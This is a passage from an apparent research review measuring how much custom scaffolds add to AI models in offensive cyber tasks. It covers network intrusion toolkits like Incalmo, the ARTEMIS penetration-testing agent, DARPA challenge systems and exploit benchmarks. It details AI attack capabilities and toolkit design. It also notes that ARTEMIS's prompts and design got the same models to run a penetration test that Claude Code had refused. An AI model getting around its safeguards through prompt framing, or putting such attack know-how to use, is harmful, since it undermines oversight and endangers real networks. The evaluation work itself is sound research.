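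On average, solve rates differ little between scaffolds. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three scaffolds with seven models and found no average difference between any two scaffolds on 45 hard tasks. Each scaffold was the best of the three for at least one model. On 447 tasks, Claude Code and the minimal mini-SWE-agent were within 2 percentage points of each other on average. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found gaps of 0 to 8 points among three scaffolds, but with only 50 tasks it could not distinguish most of these gaps from zero. The number of tokens used per solved task, by contrast, varied 40-fold.

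*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in each of three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. If about half of all attempts succeed, those shares correspond to typical differences in success rate of roughly 3 percentage points between scaffolds and 8 between models. For some models, the scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

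With recent models, fuller scaffolds sometimes made results worse. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared three of them with mini-swe-agent on 58 chains of coding work. None improved the solve rate of any of the four models tested, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In five of the 12 pairings of a model with a fuller scaffold, the fuller scaffold was clearly worse than mini-swe-agent; chance alone would usually produce no such cases. GLM-5.3-Flash broke protected tests in 26% of chains with mini-swe-agent and in 36% to 62% with the fuller scaffolds.

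These results fit the weak trend in micjm's November analysis for stronger models to lose less in a generic harness.

### Whether weak models explain the large effects

Some coding studies report much larger scaffold effects, many of them with older models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published software-repair scores that range from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the scaffold. The teams did not run their agents under matched conditions, so part of those ranges may have other causes. Still, gaps of 16 to 20 points with 2024 models and a few points with 2026 models are consistent with a shrinking advantage.

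Scaffold choice sometimes made the most difference for stronger models, so model weakness can't explain every large gap between scaffolds. Starace's largest gap occurred with Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models in that study, although the size of the gap depended heavily on which runs were counted. In Wiz's results for Claude models, the gap between Claude Code and Gemini CLI was also largest for the strongest model in the table. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, the large gain went to GPT-5 Mini rather than to the weaker open-source models.

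Lack of context can limit an agent more than lack of ability. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a coding agent to a context window of 20,480 tokens, far less than current models can take in. One version of the scaffold kept the full conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With the same model, the second version raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 of 169 tasks. The changes also helped three other models without retuning.

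The small context window makes this result a poor guide to how coding agents perform in normal use. It may be a better guide to long attacks, which can fill even a large window with scan results and failed attempts. The helpful changes contained no security knowledge, so a generic agent could adopt them too.

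## The same network attacks with and without a custom toolkit, across model generations

Tests on whole networks should show whether specialised scaffolds keep their advantage longest on attacks that cross several machines. The most direct evidence comes from Incalmo, a toolkit that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built for such attacks. Several generations of Anthropic's Claude models have attacked one of its test networks, some with the toolkit and some with only a shell.

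### How Incalmo divides the work

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) first studied how agents fail on networks. The best existing agent they tried, ExpertPromptShell, consists of a shell and a prompt they wrote with a specialist at a leading AI company. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of its attempts were unrelated to any route to the target, and it made technical errors in 6% to 41% of the relevant ones.

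Even after breaking into a machine, the agent often repeated the original exploit for every command instead of installing software to control the machine. This approach becomes less reliable with each additional machine in the chain. Its context also filled with detail. In one run, it held 54,000 tokens after 108 commands, and a single command had returned over 30,000 characters, mostly file paths.

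Incalmo takes this low-level work away from the model. The model chooses from five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for useful information, and copying data out. It requests these tasks by writing short Python functions, so one request can cover many machines. Ordinary programs, written in advance by experts, carry out each task. To move to a particular machine, for instance, the program checks which known weaknesses that machine has, picks a matching exploit from a library and runs it.

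Incalmo records every machine, service and login found so far in a database that the model can query. A separate service works out which routes to a target look open, and a control server maintains the connection to captured machines. Incalmo supplies security knowledge, memory and reliable tools, while the model still decides what to do next.

One of the test networks imitates the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. It has 50 machines, including 48 databases that hold the data to steal. In a run that Singer and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4 first had Incalmo capture a web server that gave it no further access. The model then chose another server, had the toolkit search it, and found logins for the databases. It then had the toolkit copy the data out of all 48. The researchers' reference solution divides the complete theft into 246 tasks, but with Incalmo a model can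 handle the repetitive tasks with a loop.

### From ten networks to forty

The first round of tests covered six models and ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. In Anthropic's 2025 summary of the results, models with Incalmo fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed an attack on any network, and only Claude Sonnet 3.5 obtained anything, a single file.

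Singer and colleagues later expanded the set to 40 networks and named it MHBench. A program generated the 30 new networks by creating two to four subnetworks in each, placing weaknesses at random, and checking that every target was reachable. The targets are sensitive data on ten of the 40 networks and full control of key machines on the rest. Incalmo and ExpertPromptShell both ran Sonnet 4, with five attempts at each network and 75 minutes per attempt.

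| Result with Sonnet 4, in networks out of 40 | ExpertPromptShell | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one target in any of five attempts | 3 | 37 |
| At least one target in every attempt | 0 | 28 |
| At least half of the targets, over all attempts | 0 | 21 |
| Every target, over all attempts | 0 | 9 |

On the first measure, Incalmo raised the success rate by 85 percentage points. It removed 92% of the shell agent's failures and multiplied the odds of success by about 150. This gain is much larger than MAPTA's lead over plain Codex on web tasks, which was under 10 points. But the first measure is lenient, because one stolen file in five attempts counts as a success. Incalmo obtained every target on fewer than a quarter of the networks.

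ExpertPromptShell was also a weak baseline by current standards. It kept every command's output in its context, whereas a coding agent such as Codex would have summarised it. On the XBOW web tasks, plain Codex scored 26 points higher than a bare shell agent with the same model. Singer and colleagues tried several other hacking agents on ten of the networks, and none did better than ExpertPromptShell, but they did not try a mature coding agent. Some of the 85 points may therefore come from general-purpose engineering, but it is unlikely that all of them do, given how often the model chose the wrong task or made mistakes carrying out the right one.

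The comparison also does not include OpenAI's reasoning models or GPT-5, because OpenAI's safeguards blocked the attacks. It therefore leaves out some of the strongest models of the time.

### What the toolkit contributed

The choice of model made little difference with Incalmo. Singer and colleagues ran ten models with it on the ten original networks, ranging from small models such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini to Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model obtained at least one target on six to nine networks. The small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine networks, while larger models with ExpertPromptShell succeeded on two. The count of nine apparently includes any network where at least one small model succeeded. On the Equifax network, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo obtained all the data in every database, while Sonnet 4 with a shell obtained a single file.

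The researchers conclude that the toolkit's abstractions matter more than model size. This conclusion is fair for these models and networks, and it suggests that the toolkit made up for ability the smaller models lacked.

To find out which parts of Incalmo helped, the researchers removed them in turn. Without direct access to the services that track the network and find routes, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. When the five high-level tasks were replaced with 19 small actions, such as reading a file, none of the ten models succeeded on any network. This version did not let models write their own commands, so it was more restrictive than an ordinary shell, and models did worse with it than with a shell. The second result therefore shows that a menu of small actions is a poor interface, but not how much the high-level tasks add to a shell.

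In a further experiment on three networks, Sonnet 3.5 planned the attack as before but also carried out tasks itself again, with at most ten exchanges per task. It failed on every network when it took over all five kinds of task, but succeeded on all three when it took over only movement between machines and left the rest to the expert programs. This roughly matches the toy model of step reliability, in which a model can be good enough at one kind of step and still fail an attack that depends on all of them. The paper reports similar results for Sonnet 4.

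Expert-written actions were not enough without a language model either. Singer and colleagues tested Caldera, an older automated attack system with over 1,000 actions and several ways of choosing among them. It made little progress on the ten networks and often attacked the machine it was running on. Caldera differs from Incalmo in more than the lack of a language model, but its failure suggests that the model's planning was important.

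A more serious reservation is that the 85-point gain measures what a toolkit adds when its tools fit the target. Anthropic acknowledges that some of Incalmo's tools were "built specifically with these research scenarios in mind", and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks. The toolkit already had a working exploit for the flaw on the Equifax network, for example. The 30 generated networks only partly answer this objection. They test whether Incalmo works on unfamiliar layouts, but the researchers designed both the toolkit and the networks, and the toolkit was built to handle the kinds of flaws they contain.

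### The Equifax network with newer Claude models

By September 2025, Anthropic had stopped using Incalmo to test new models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the technical report released with the model, explains that models had improved enough to no longer need it. Sonnet 4.5 instead had a shell on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard security tools.

A January 2026 follow-up compares three attacks on the Equifax network stage by stage. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 3.5 with only a shell never reached the network. It searched its own machine, concluded the environment was too restricted, and stopped without scanning for targets.

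With Incalmo, the same model found the servers in seconds. The toolkit identified the weakness, broke in, and recovered 48 database logins. The model then had the toolkit use each login in turn.

Using a shell, Sonnet 4.5 did what the toolkit had done for Sonnet 3.5. It scanned the network in about two minutes and recognised the web application. Without looking anything up, it identified a flaw public since 2017 and wrote a working exploit. It then found keys on the captured server and went through that server to reach databases it could not contact directly.

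Anthropic infers that Sonnet 3.5 could already reason strategically but lacked technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems by itself. With only a shell, however, Sonnet 3.5 failed before it needed to know anything about exploits, because it never looked for the target. Incalmo offers only five actions, including "scan a network", so the toolkit may have supplied part of the strategy as well as the technique.

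The amounts of data also differed. The table combines Anthropic's comparison with Singer and colleagues' results for Sonnet 4.

| Model | With only a shell | With Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.5 | Nothing | 48 files |
| Sonnet 4 | Data from one database | Data from all 48 databases |
| Sonnet 4.5 | "2+" files, with success in 2 of 5 attempts | No result reported |

The main text of the follow-up, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, makes the stronger claim that Sonnet 4.5 took "all" of the simulated personal information. Both accounts can be true if the stage-by-stage comparison shows only part of a successful attack. But that comparison counts only "2+" files, so it doesn't establish that Sonnet 4.5 took as much as a weaker model did with the toolkit. In the system card, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 obtained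 a larger share of the targets than the other Claude models, but all the models had only a shell.

Two successes in five attempts are also compatible with a true success rate from about 5% to 85% (95% confidence interval). The improvement was more gradual than it looks from comparing only Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Sonnet 4 had already obtained data from one database with a shell.

General progress may not fully explain Sonnet 4.5's results, because Anthropic had deliberately worked on the model's ability to find and fix security weaknesses. That training may have given the model some of the expertise that engineers once put into a toolkit. By contrast, Anthropic thinks the security skills of Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, probably come from general ability and not from targeted training.

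### The run that nobody has reported

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on nine networks, including the Equifax network. On four of the nine, including a 30-machine network where no earlier model had succeeded, at least one Claude model with a shell obtained a target. Anthropic reports that no model obtained anything on the other five, and the January follow-up confirms that Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress on them without the toolkit.

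The system card nevertheless concludes that specialised harnesses "become less necessary as the base model improves". The first four networks support this. The other five, where Sonnet 4.5 failed with a shell, are evidence against it, because older, weaker models with Incalmo had probably already succeeded on at least four of them. In the 2025 tests, models with Incalmo obtained a target on all but one of the ten original networks, and the card's reference to the Incalmo paper suggests that Anthropic took its nine networks from those ten.

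Measuring the scaffold gain for Sonnet 4.5 would require running it with Incalmo on the same networks. Neither the system card nor the follow-up reports such a run, and the newest Claude model in Singer and colleagues' tests is Sonnet 4. Without it, even the direction of change is uncertain:

- With Sonnet 4, the shell agent succeeded on two of the ten original networks. Incalmo succeeded on between six and nine, the range for all ten models. The gain was therefore between 40 and 70 points.
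- With Sonnet 4.5, the shell succeeded on at most four of nine networks. If it did succeed on four, and Incalmo would have succeeded on eight or nine, the gain would be 44 or 56 points.

The second range lies inside the first. Sonnet 4.5's results with a shell are good evidence that a toolkit is no longer necessary on some networks, but they don't show that toolkits help less on average.

A better model might also benefit more from Incalmo. On the three MHBench networks where Sonnet 4 failed with the toolkit, the model had to scan from both inside and outside the network, and it did not seem to understand that the results could differ. Singer and colleagues found that in other runs, models took one target and stopped, although they could have used the toolkit to find routes to more. These are failures of planning, which Incalmo leaves to the model. If Sonnet 4.5 plans better, it should also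 get better results with the toolkit, particularly in how much data it takes.

Incalmo's code is public, and the missing run would be cheap. The most expensive attempt in the original study cost about $15. At that price, five attempts on each of the nine networks would cost about $675.

### Later models on the UK institute's ranges

More recent models have completed long network attacks, though on different networks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a cyber range (a simulated network for multi-step attacks) called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours.

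In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack. Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, finished the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The later version of Mythos Preview also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. That range simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network before reaching the equipment. With ten attempts each, the difference between three and six successes on "The Last Ones" could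 easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.37). The first success on "Cooling Tower" is somewhat better evidence that the later version had improved.

AISI gave these agents access to the network from the start, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had to break into the Equifax network from outside. The agents could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and their scores were still rising at that limit. With Incalmo, no attempt used as many as 6 million. The networks are too different for a direct comparison, but the figures suggest that a toolkit could still save many tokens after a model can succeed without it.

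AISI stopped its runs with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o at 10 million tokens, a tenth of the newest models' budget. Some of the progress between generations on the range could therefore reflect larger budgets, unless one compares all the models at 10 million tokens.

AISI's two posts don't list the tools the agents had on the ranges, and they mention no toolkit like Incalmo. On AISI's separate tasks, which each test one skill, such as exploiting a website, the agents had a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. Even so, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert more than eight hours. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. AISI says that the simple scaffold and small token budget understate what the models can do, but a better scaffold could hardly raise the success rate on tasks like these.

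Success rates of 30% to 60% on the ranges leave plenty of room for a specialised scaffold to improve them. AISI did not test one there, so its results show that recent models can finish a long attack without a toolkit like Incalmo, but they don't rule out that such a toolkit would help.

Two ranges are also a narrow basis for conclusions about network attacks in general. *RangeFactory* (2026) addresses this by automatically joining single-machine tasks into larger networks. Its benchmark has 1,148 networks, built from 287 attack chains. Even the leading agents were substantially better at breaking into the first machines than at continuing through the rest of the chain. Incalmo's control server and its record of the network are meant to help with that kind of difficulty, so testing a similar toolkit on these networks would be particularly informative.

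### Known flaws and undefended networks

Nearly all of these results concern networks with known weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords. This makes a shell look better than it would against less familiar targets, because a model can recall a famous flaw from its training data. Sonnet 4.5's success depended on immediately recognizing the flaw behind one of the best-known breaches in history. A toolkit that could look up an equally old but obscure flaw might keep a larger advantage.

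MHBench is also public, so newer models may have seen its networks in training. That would help a model working alone more than one whose toolkit already contains the exploits, so the advantage from the scaffold would appear to shrink faster than it really does. Singer and colleagues recognise the risk and plan to keep some future tests private.

Neither approach has had much success against unknown flaws on whole networks. Incalmo excludes them by design. Outside testers ran Mythos Preview in a properly configured environment with up-to-date software, and it found no new way in, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's system card.

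The networks also had no one defending them. AISI's ranges did not penalize agents for actions that would have set off alarms. It is hard to predict whether defenders would hinder agents more with a toolkit or without one. A toolkit that always scans and moves in the same way gives defenders a pattern to detect, and its programs can't adapt when something blocks them. But an agent with a shell may make dozens of irrelevant attempts, any of which could expose it. Incalmo's users can add versions of its tasks that are harder to detect, but someone has to write them.

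The lack of defenders will also soon make it harder to measure how much a scaffold helps. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports attacker success rates of 41% to 100% on fixed networks, including professional exercises with more than 20 machines, and proposes adding AI defenders that improve along with the attackers. AISI expects undefended ranges to stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and is adding active defences to its own ranges. If those defences lower success rates, they will also leave room to measure whether a toolkit still helps.

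## Evidence from a live network, real software and a real intrusion campaign

On real targets, an agent must judge which of its findings are genuine and when it has searched enough, whereas practice targets have a hidden flag or a list of planted flaws that shows whether an attack succeeded. Few studies use real targets, and most of those change the model and the scaffold at the same time.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

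The best comparison took place on a large research university's computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) paid ten security professionals to spend about ten hours each looking for weaknesses. They gave the same job to six existing agents and to their own scaffold, ARTEMIS.

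In ARTEMIS, a supervisor works through a long to-do list and hands jobs to sub-agents, which are modified copies of Codex. Up to eight sub-agents ran at once. A separate module writes instructions for each job, and a triage component tries to reproduce every finding before submitting it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the scaffold summarises the work, clears the context and starts a new session.

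The researchers ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 throughout and once with a mix of models. In the mixed version, five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took turns as supervisor, and the sub-agents used Claude Sonnet 4. CyAgent, in the table below, is the simple agent from the Cybench benchmark.

| Participant | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
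| Best professional | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The mixed version came second overall, behind one professional. The GPT-5 version beat five of the ten professionals, Codex beat two, and CyAgent beat none.

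The other three agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, so we learn little about what they could have found. ARTEMIS ran on the same models without refusing, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its design and prompts. Incalmo, the network toolkit, stalled during early exploration, which they attribute to its rigid task structure. This is some evidence that a toolkit can do very well on networks that suit it and fail completely on others.

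### Codex and ARTEMIS with the same model

The two GPT-5 runs are the only comparison between ARTEMIS and a generic coding agent that uses the same model for both. ARTEMIS scored 14.6 points higher, but how much that lead matters depends on the scoring method.

Each valid finding earns severity points: 8 for critical, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. It also earns complexity points, based on ratings of how hard the weakness was to detect (*D*) and to exploit (*E*). An agent gets *D* + *E* for exploiting the weakness, or *D* − 0.2*E* for only confirming it. For example, a default password on a server's management controller counts as critical and rates 3 for both, so exploiting it earns 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points, and one more such finding would have brought Codex almost level.

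Only 3 of the 14.6 points come from severity. Each agent found two critical weaknesses, and Codex found two of high severity to ARTEMIS's one. On critical and high-severity findings alone, Codex would have led by 38.6 points to 37. ARTEMIS owed its lead to three lesser findings, including 10 points for error messages that exposed internal details. (The published list of findings labels one agent A0 without explanation, but its points add up exactly to Codex's score.)

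None of Codex's four findings was among ARTEMIS's six. The two sets together would have scored 91.8 points, enough for third place. Each agent evidently found only a small part of what was there, and either might have found something quite different on a second run.

The agents also worked for very different lengths of time. Codex stopped in under 20 minutes, whereas ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the researchers scored the first ten. Keeping an agent working helps, but it requires no security expertise, and nobody restarted Codex repeatedly over ten hours to see how much of the gap would remain. The triage component made no visible difference to the share of valid submissions in this comparison, which was 55% for ARTEMIS and 57% for Codex.

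Each agent was run only once, so nobody can estimate how much the totals would vary by chance. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are too small for adequately powered hypothesis tests. The study shows that an agent can compete with professionals on a live network, which no practice target could have shown. But it gives no usable estimate of the scaffold's effect, and once both agents get the same amount of time, it is uncertain whether the scaffold helps or hurts.

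The size of ARTEMIS's lead also depends on the baseline. It led CyAgent with the same model by 33.8 points, more than twice its lead over Codex. The two ARTEMIS runs differed by even more, 42 points. Lin and colleagues attribute that gap to the models, but the mixed version also changed supervisors between sessions to bring in fresh ideas, so part of the gap may be a scaffold effect.

ARTEMIS brought no clear benefit on short tasks. On Cybench, it solved 48.6% of tasks with GPT-5, compared with 45.9% for CyAgent. The researchers attributed this gap of about one task to chance. They had expected no clear benefit because the scaffold adds planning and persistence rather than security knowledge. The toy model of step reliability predicts the same result.

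A further test suggests that a scaffold could still help by guiding the model on where to look. The researchers picked four weaknesses that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave the GPT-5 version hints of varying detail. It found each of the four with at least one level of hint, so its main difficulty was working out where to look, more than carrying out the attack. It also tended to report the first weakness it found on a machine and move on, sometimes missing a worse one.

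All the models in the study date from 2025, and Lin and colleagues leave tests of other models and designs to future work. They also mention a second version of ARTEMIS, which they designed after studying one professional's approach, but they do not make clear which version they scored. If they scored the second version, ARTEMIS benefited from a lesson learned on the same network.

### The engineered systems of DARPA's challenge

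Searching source code for unknown flaws is a different job, and some of the most elaborate scaffolds built by 2025 were for this job. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws.

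*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined the finalists' code and results. Zhang and some co-authors work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the team behind the winning system, Atlantis. Atlantis combined several independent methods of finding flaws with eight repair agents. Another finalist, Artiphishell, had 53 components. Nearly all the systems used language models alongside fuzzing, an older technique that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes.

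Atlantis scored 392.8 points and the runner-up, Buttercup, scored 219.4, mostly because Atlantis kept working for all 143 hours while the second- and third-placed systems stopped partway through, so sophistication did not decide the ranking. Buttercup used mid-priced models because its builders believed that dividing the work carefully made expensive reasoning models unnecessary. The fourth-placed team had AI write over 90% of its code, so not every scaffold in the competition was literally hand-built.

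Zhang and colleagues then tested simpler methods. Ordinary fuzzing on many processors found 34 of the 63 flaws. For repairs, they compared plain Claude Code with a small security-specific agent. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received an input that triggered the flaw, and had three runs per flaw.

| Repairs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of 63 flaws | Claude Code | Security-specific agent |
|---|---|---|
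| Passed all automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| Also correct on human review | 33 | 31 |
| Model cost | $120 | $222 |

The specialised agent produced two fewer correct repairs and cost nearly twice as much. Without the human review, it would have appeared better. The reviewers rejected faulty repairs, such as those that suppressed a crash without fixing its cause or changed what the program did. The specialised agent was minimal, so this result is evidence against some security-specific prompts and search tools, but not against the finalists' full systems.

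The full systems achieved more than the simple methods. Together they found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, which Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to language models. They also repaired 16 flaws that neither simple agent could repair, but failed to repair nine that at least one simple agent had repaired under laboratory conditions. Long build times, missing crash inputs and system failures explain much of that shortfall. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied the basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

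This strongly supports engineering the system that runs a model, but not engineering the model's reasoning. Someone still had to keep dozens of jobs running for six days, find the crash inputs, and discard duplicates. A coding agent that receives one flaw at a time, with a crash already found, faces none of those problems.

### How simple Anthropic's setup was

Eight months after the final, Anthropic reported finding thousands of serious flaws with Claude Mythos Preview and a far simpler scaffold. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that they used the same scaffold for all the previously unknown flaws they describe. They placed a program and its source code in a sealed container, started Claude Code, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model chose what to read,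 which possible flaws to investigate and how to test for them.

The researchers added three things around that loop:

- The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws.
- Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the most promising, so that parallel runs would not keep finding the same flaw.
- A final agent judged whether each report was real and important. Human experts checked the most severe ones before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

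The setup had no attack planner, library of exploits or fixed sequence of steps, so by the definitions used here it is a generic agent with organised repetition and a final check. About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

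The agents also had a reliable way to check their findings. Most of the flaws involve errors in handling memory, which a standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues had yet to see a false alarm in their work on FFmpeg, a video library. Logic flaws can't be confirmed with the same near-certainty, because the program does something its designers never intended without breaking any rule that a tool can check.

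The case for crediting the model comes from tests in which Anthropic gave different models the same task. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

Outside benchmarks show the same pattern. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, which covers 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. With the benchmark's common harness, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the flaws, and no other tested model did so on any. The only other success on the scoreboard came from a model using a proprietary scaffold, which achieved full code execution on two flaws. The scaffold may therefore have added two successes, while the change of model added 21. Anthropic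 ran the Claude trials itself, and the benchmark's creators verified the results.

ExploitGym is a set of 898 known flaws. With both models running in Claude Code, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw 157 times within two hours and Opus 4.6 did so 15 times. Mythos Preview still failed on more than 80% of the tasks, which left plenty of room for a specialised scaffold to improve the results.

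None of these experiments ran Mythos Preview in a specialised scaffold, so none measures the scaffold gain. They show that a new model can achieve with a simple scaffold what an older one could not. The comparison with DARPA's finalists is even less controlled. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 among the models the finalists used most. The finalists' systems also had to repair flaws and work without human help, while Anthropic's researchers could restart runs and hire experts to check the results.

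Anthropic got some of its results with more than the simple setup. For some browser exploits, the model found the first steps alone, and staff then worked with it to make the attack more severe. In other cases, researchers built scaffolds that let the model turn flaws into exploits without human help. Outsiders could check very little of this in April 2026, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of its unpublished evidence so that it can later prove the documents existed at the time, but outsiders cannot yet read them.

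By August 2026, Anthropic was offering the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, in Claude Security and planned to make it available in partners' defensive tools (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). Those partners could run the missing comparison.

### Hacktron's case for a better workflow

Hacktron, a company that sells automated security reviews, argues that a good workflow lets cheaper models compete with expensive ones. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it has published one of the few comparisons that use recent models and hold the model fixed. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested whether agents could rediscover 15 flaws that the maintainers of Fider, a web application, had already repaired. Scores are percentages that give more weight to severe flaws.

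| Underlying model | Hacktron's workflow | Generic agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% (11 flaws) | 49% in Codex (7 flaws) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% (6 flaws) | 43% in Claude Code (5 flaws) |

DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2, two cheaper models, scored 69% and 60% in Hacktron's workflow, ahead of GPT-5.5 in Codex.

The 40-point gain with GPT-5.5 is striking because plain Codex with that model solved over 92% of the XBOW web tasks. The results probably differ because an agent can stop at the first flag on XBOW, while on Fider it had to find as many flaws as possible without knowing how many there were. Pedhapati and colleagues argue that a generic agent stops with much of the code unexamined. Hacktron's workflow has the model search the code for different kinds of flaw, then checks what the model finds.

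The exact figure is not very reliable, because it is based on four flaws in one small application, apparently from a single run, and Hacktron had already used this application to compare its product with competitors'. The score also ignores false alarms. With Opus 4.8 the workflow found only one additional flaw, though Pedhapati and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards limited its performance. Codex with one agent per file, as in Anthropic's setup, would be a stronger comparison, but Hacktron objects that this would cost thousands of dollars even for a fairly small codebase.

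Hacktron's second argument is about price. *Why Mythos Doesn't Matter to Us* proposes running small models many times instead of a large model once. Hacktron tested eight models in its workflow on two known flaws in oauth2-proxy, a program that controls access to websites. GPT-5.4 nano found the first flaw in one of ten runs. If runs are independent and the true rate is 10%, the chance that at least one of twenty runs would find it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

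Those twenty runs would cost about $56, compared with $79 for one run of Claude Opus 4.6, which found the flaw in all seven of its runs. But they would also produce about 1,560 suspected flaws, including repeats, compared with Opus's 260. Hacktron had not run its checking stage, so neither price includes the cost of sorting real flaws from false ones. One success in ten is also compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

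The results with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are better evidence for the workflow. The model found one flaw in nine of ten runs and the other in all ten, at under $4 a run. Hacktron admits that it may have unintentionally tuned its prompts to this model, since its developers use cheap models for everyday testing. The experiment shows that a cheap model can find these flaws inside the workflow, but it doesn't show that the workflow was necessary, because there was no generic agent as a baseline. A researcher had originally found both flaws by prompting Claude Code, which took about $200 of model use and a day or two of his time.

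Hacktron's claim and Anthropic's results can both be true. Mythos Preview stood out on browsers and operating-system kernels, which are much more complex than most web applications, and Hacktron concedes that these targets may need the largest models.

### What builders now spend their effort on

Anthropic's researchers told the model almost nothing about how to find a flaw. They put their effort into dividing up the files, deciding which to search first and checking the reports. This suggests that the purpose of scaffolds is changing, with builders leaving the reasoning to the model and concentrating on verification, coverage and cost. ARTEMIS, with its restarts and triage, partly fits this description, as does Hacktron's workflow. On the short web tasks, the main benefit of extra roles was also lower cost, because they ended hopeless runs sooner.

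The change is far from complete. ARTEMIS writes expert instructions for every sub-agent, several of DARPA's finalists guided their models with descriptions of known types of weakness, and Hacktron annotates the code before giving it to a model. In one case, Hacktron's model found a flaw only when the prompt explained how people deploy the program. Verification isn't new either, since MAPTA had a validation agent in 2025. These systems are too few, and their purposes too different, to establish a trend across the field.

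A better argument for expecting verification to last is that stronger models find more flaws, which leaves more reports to check, so the need for checking can grow as models improve. How much a specialised scaffold can contribute depends on what is being checked. Any agent can use the same standard tool to check for memory errors, but no such tool exists for repairs, logic flaws or access to live systems. ARTEMIS reported failed logins as successful, even though it had a component meant to catch such mistakes.

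### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented real case shows that criminals and spies have the same problem with false results. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them.

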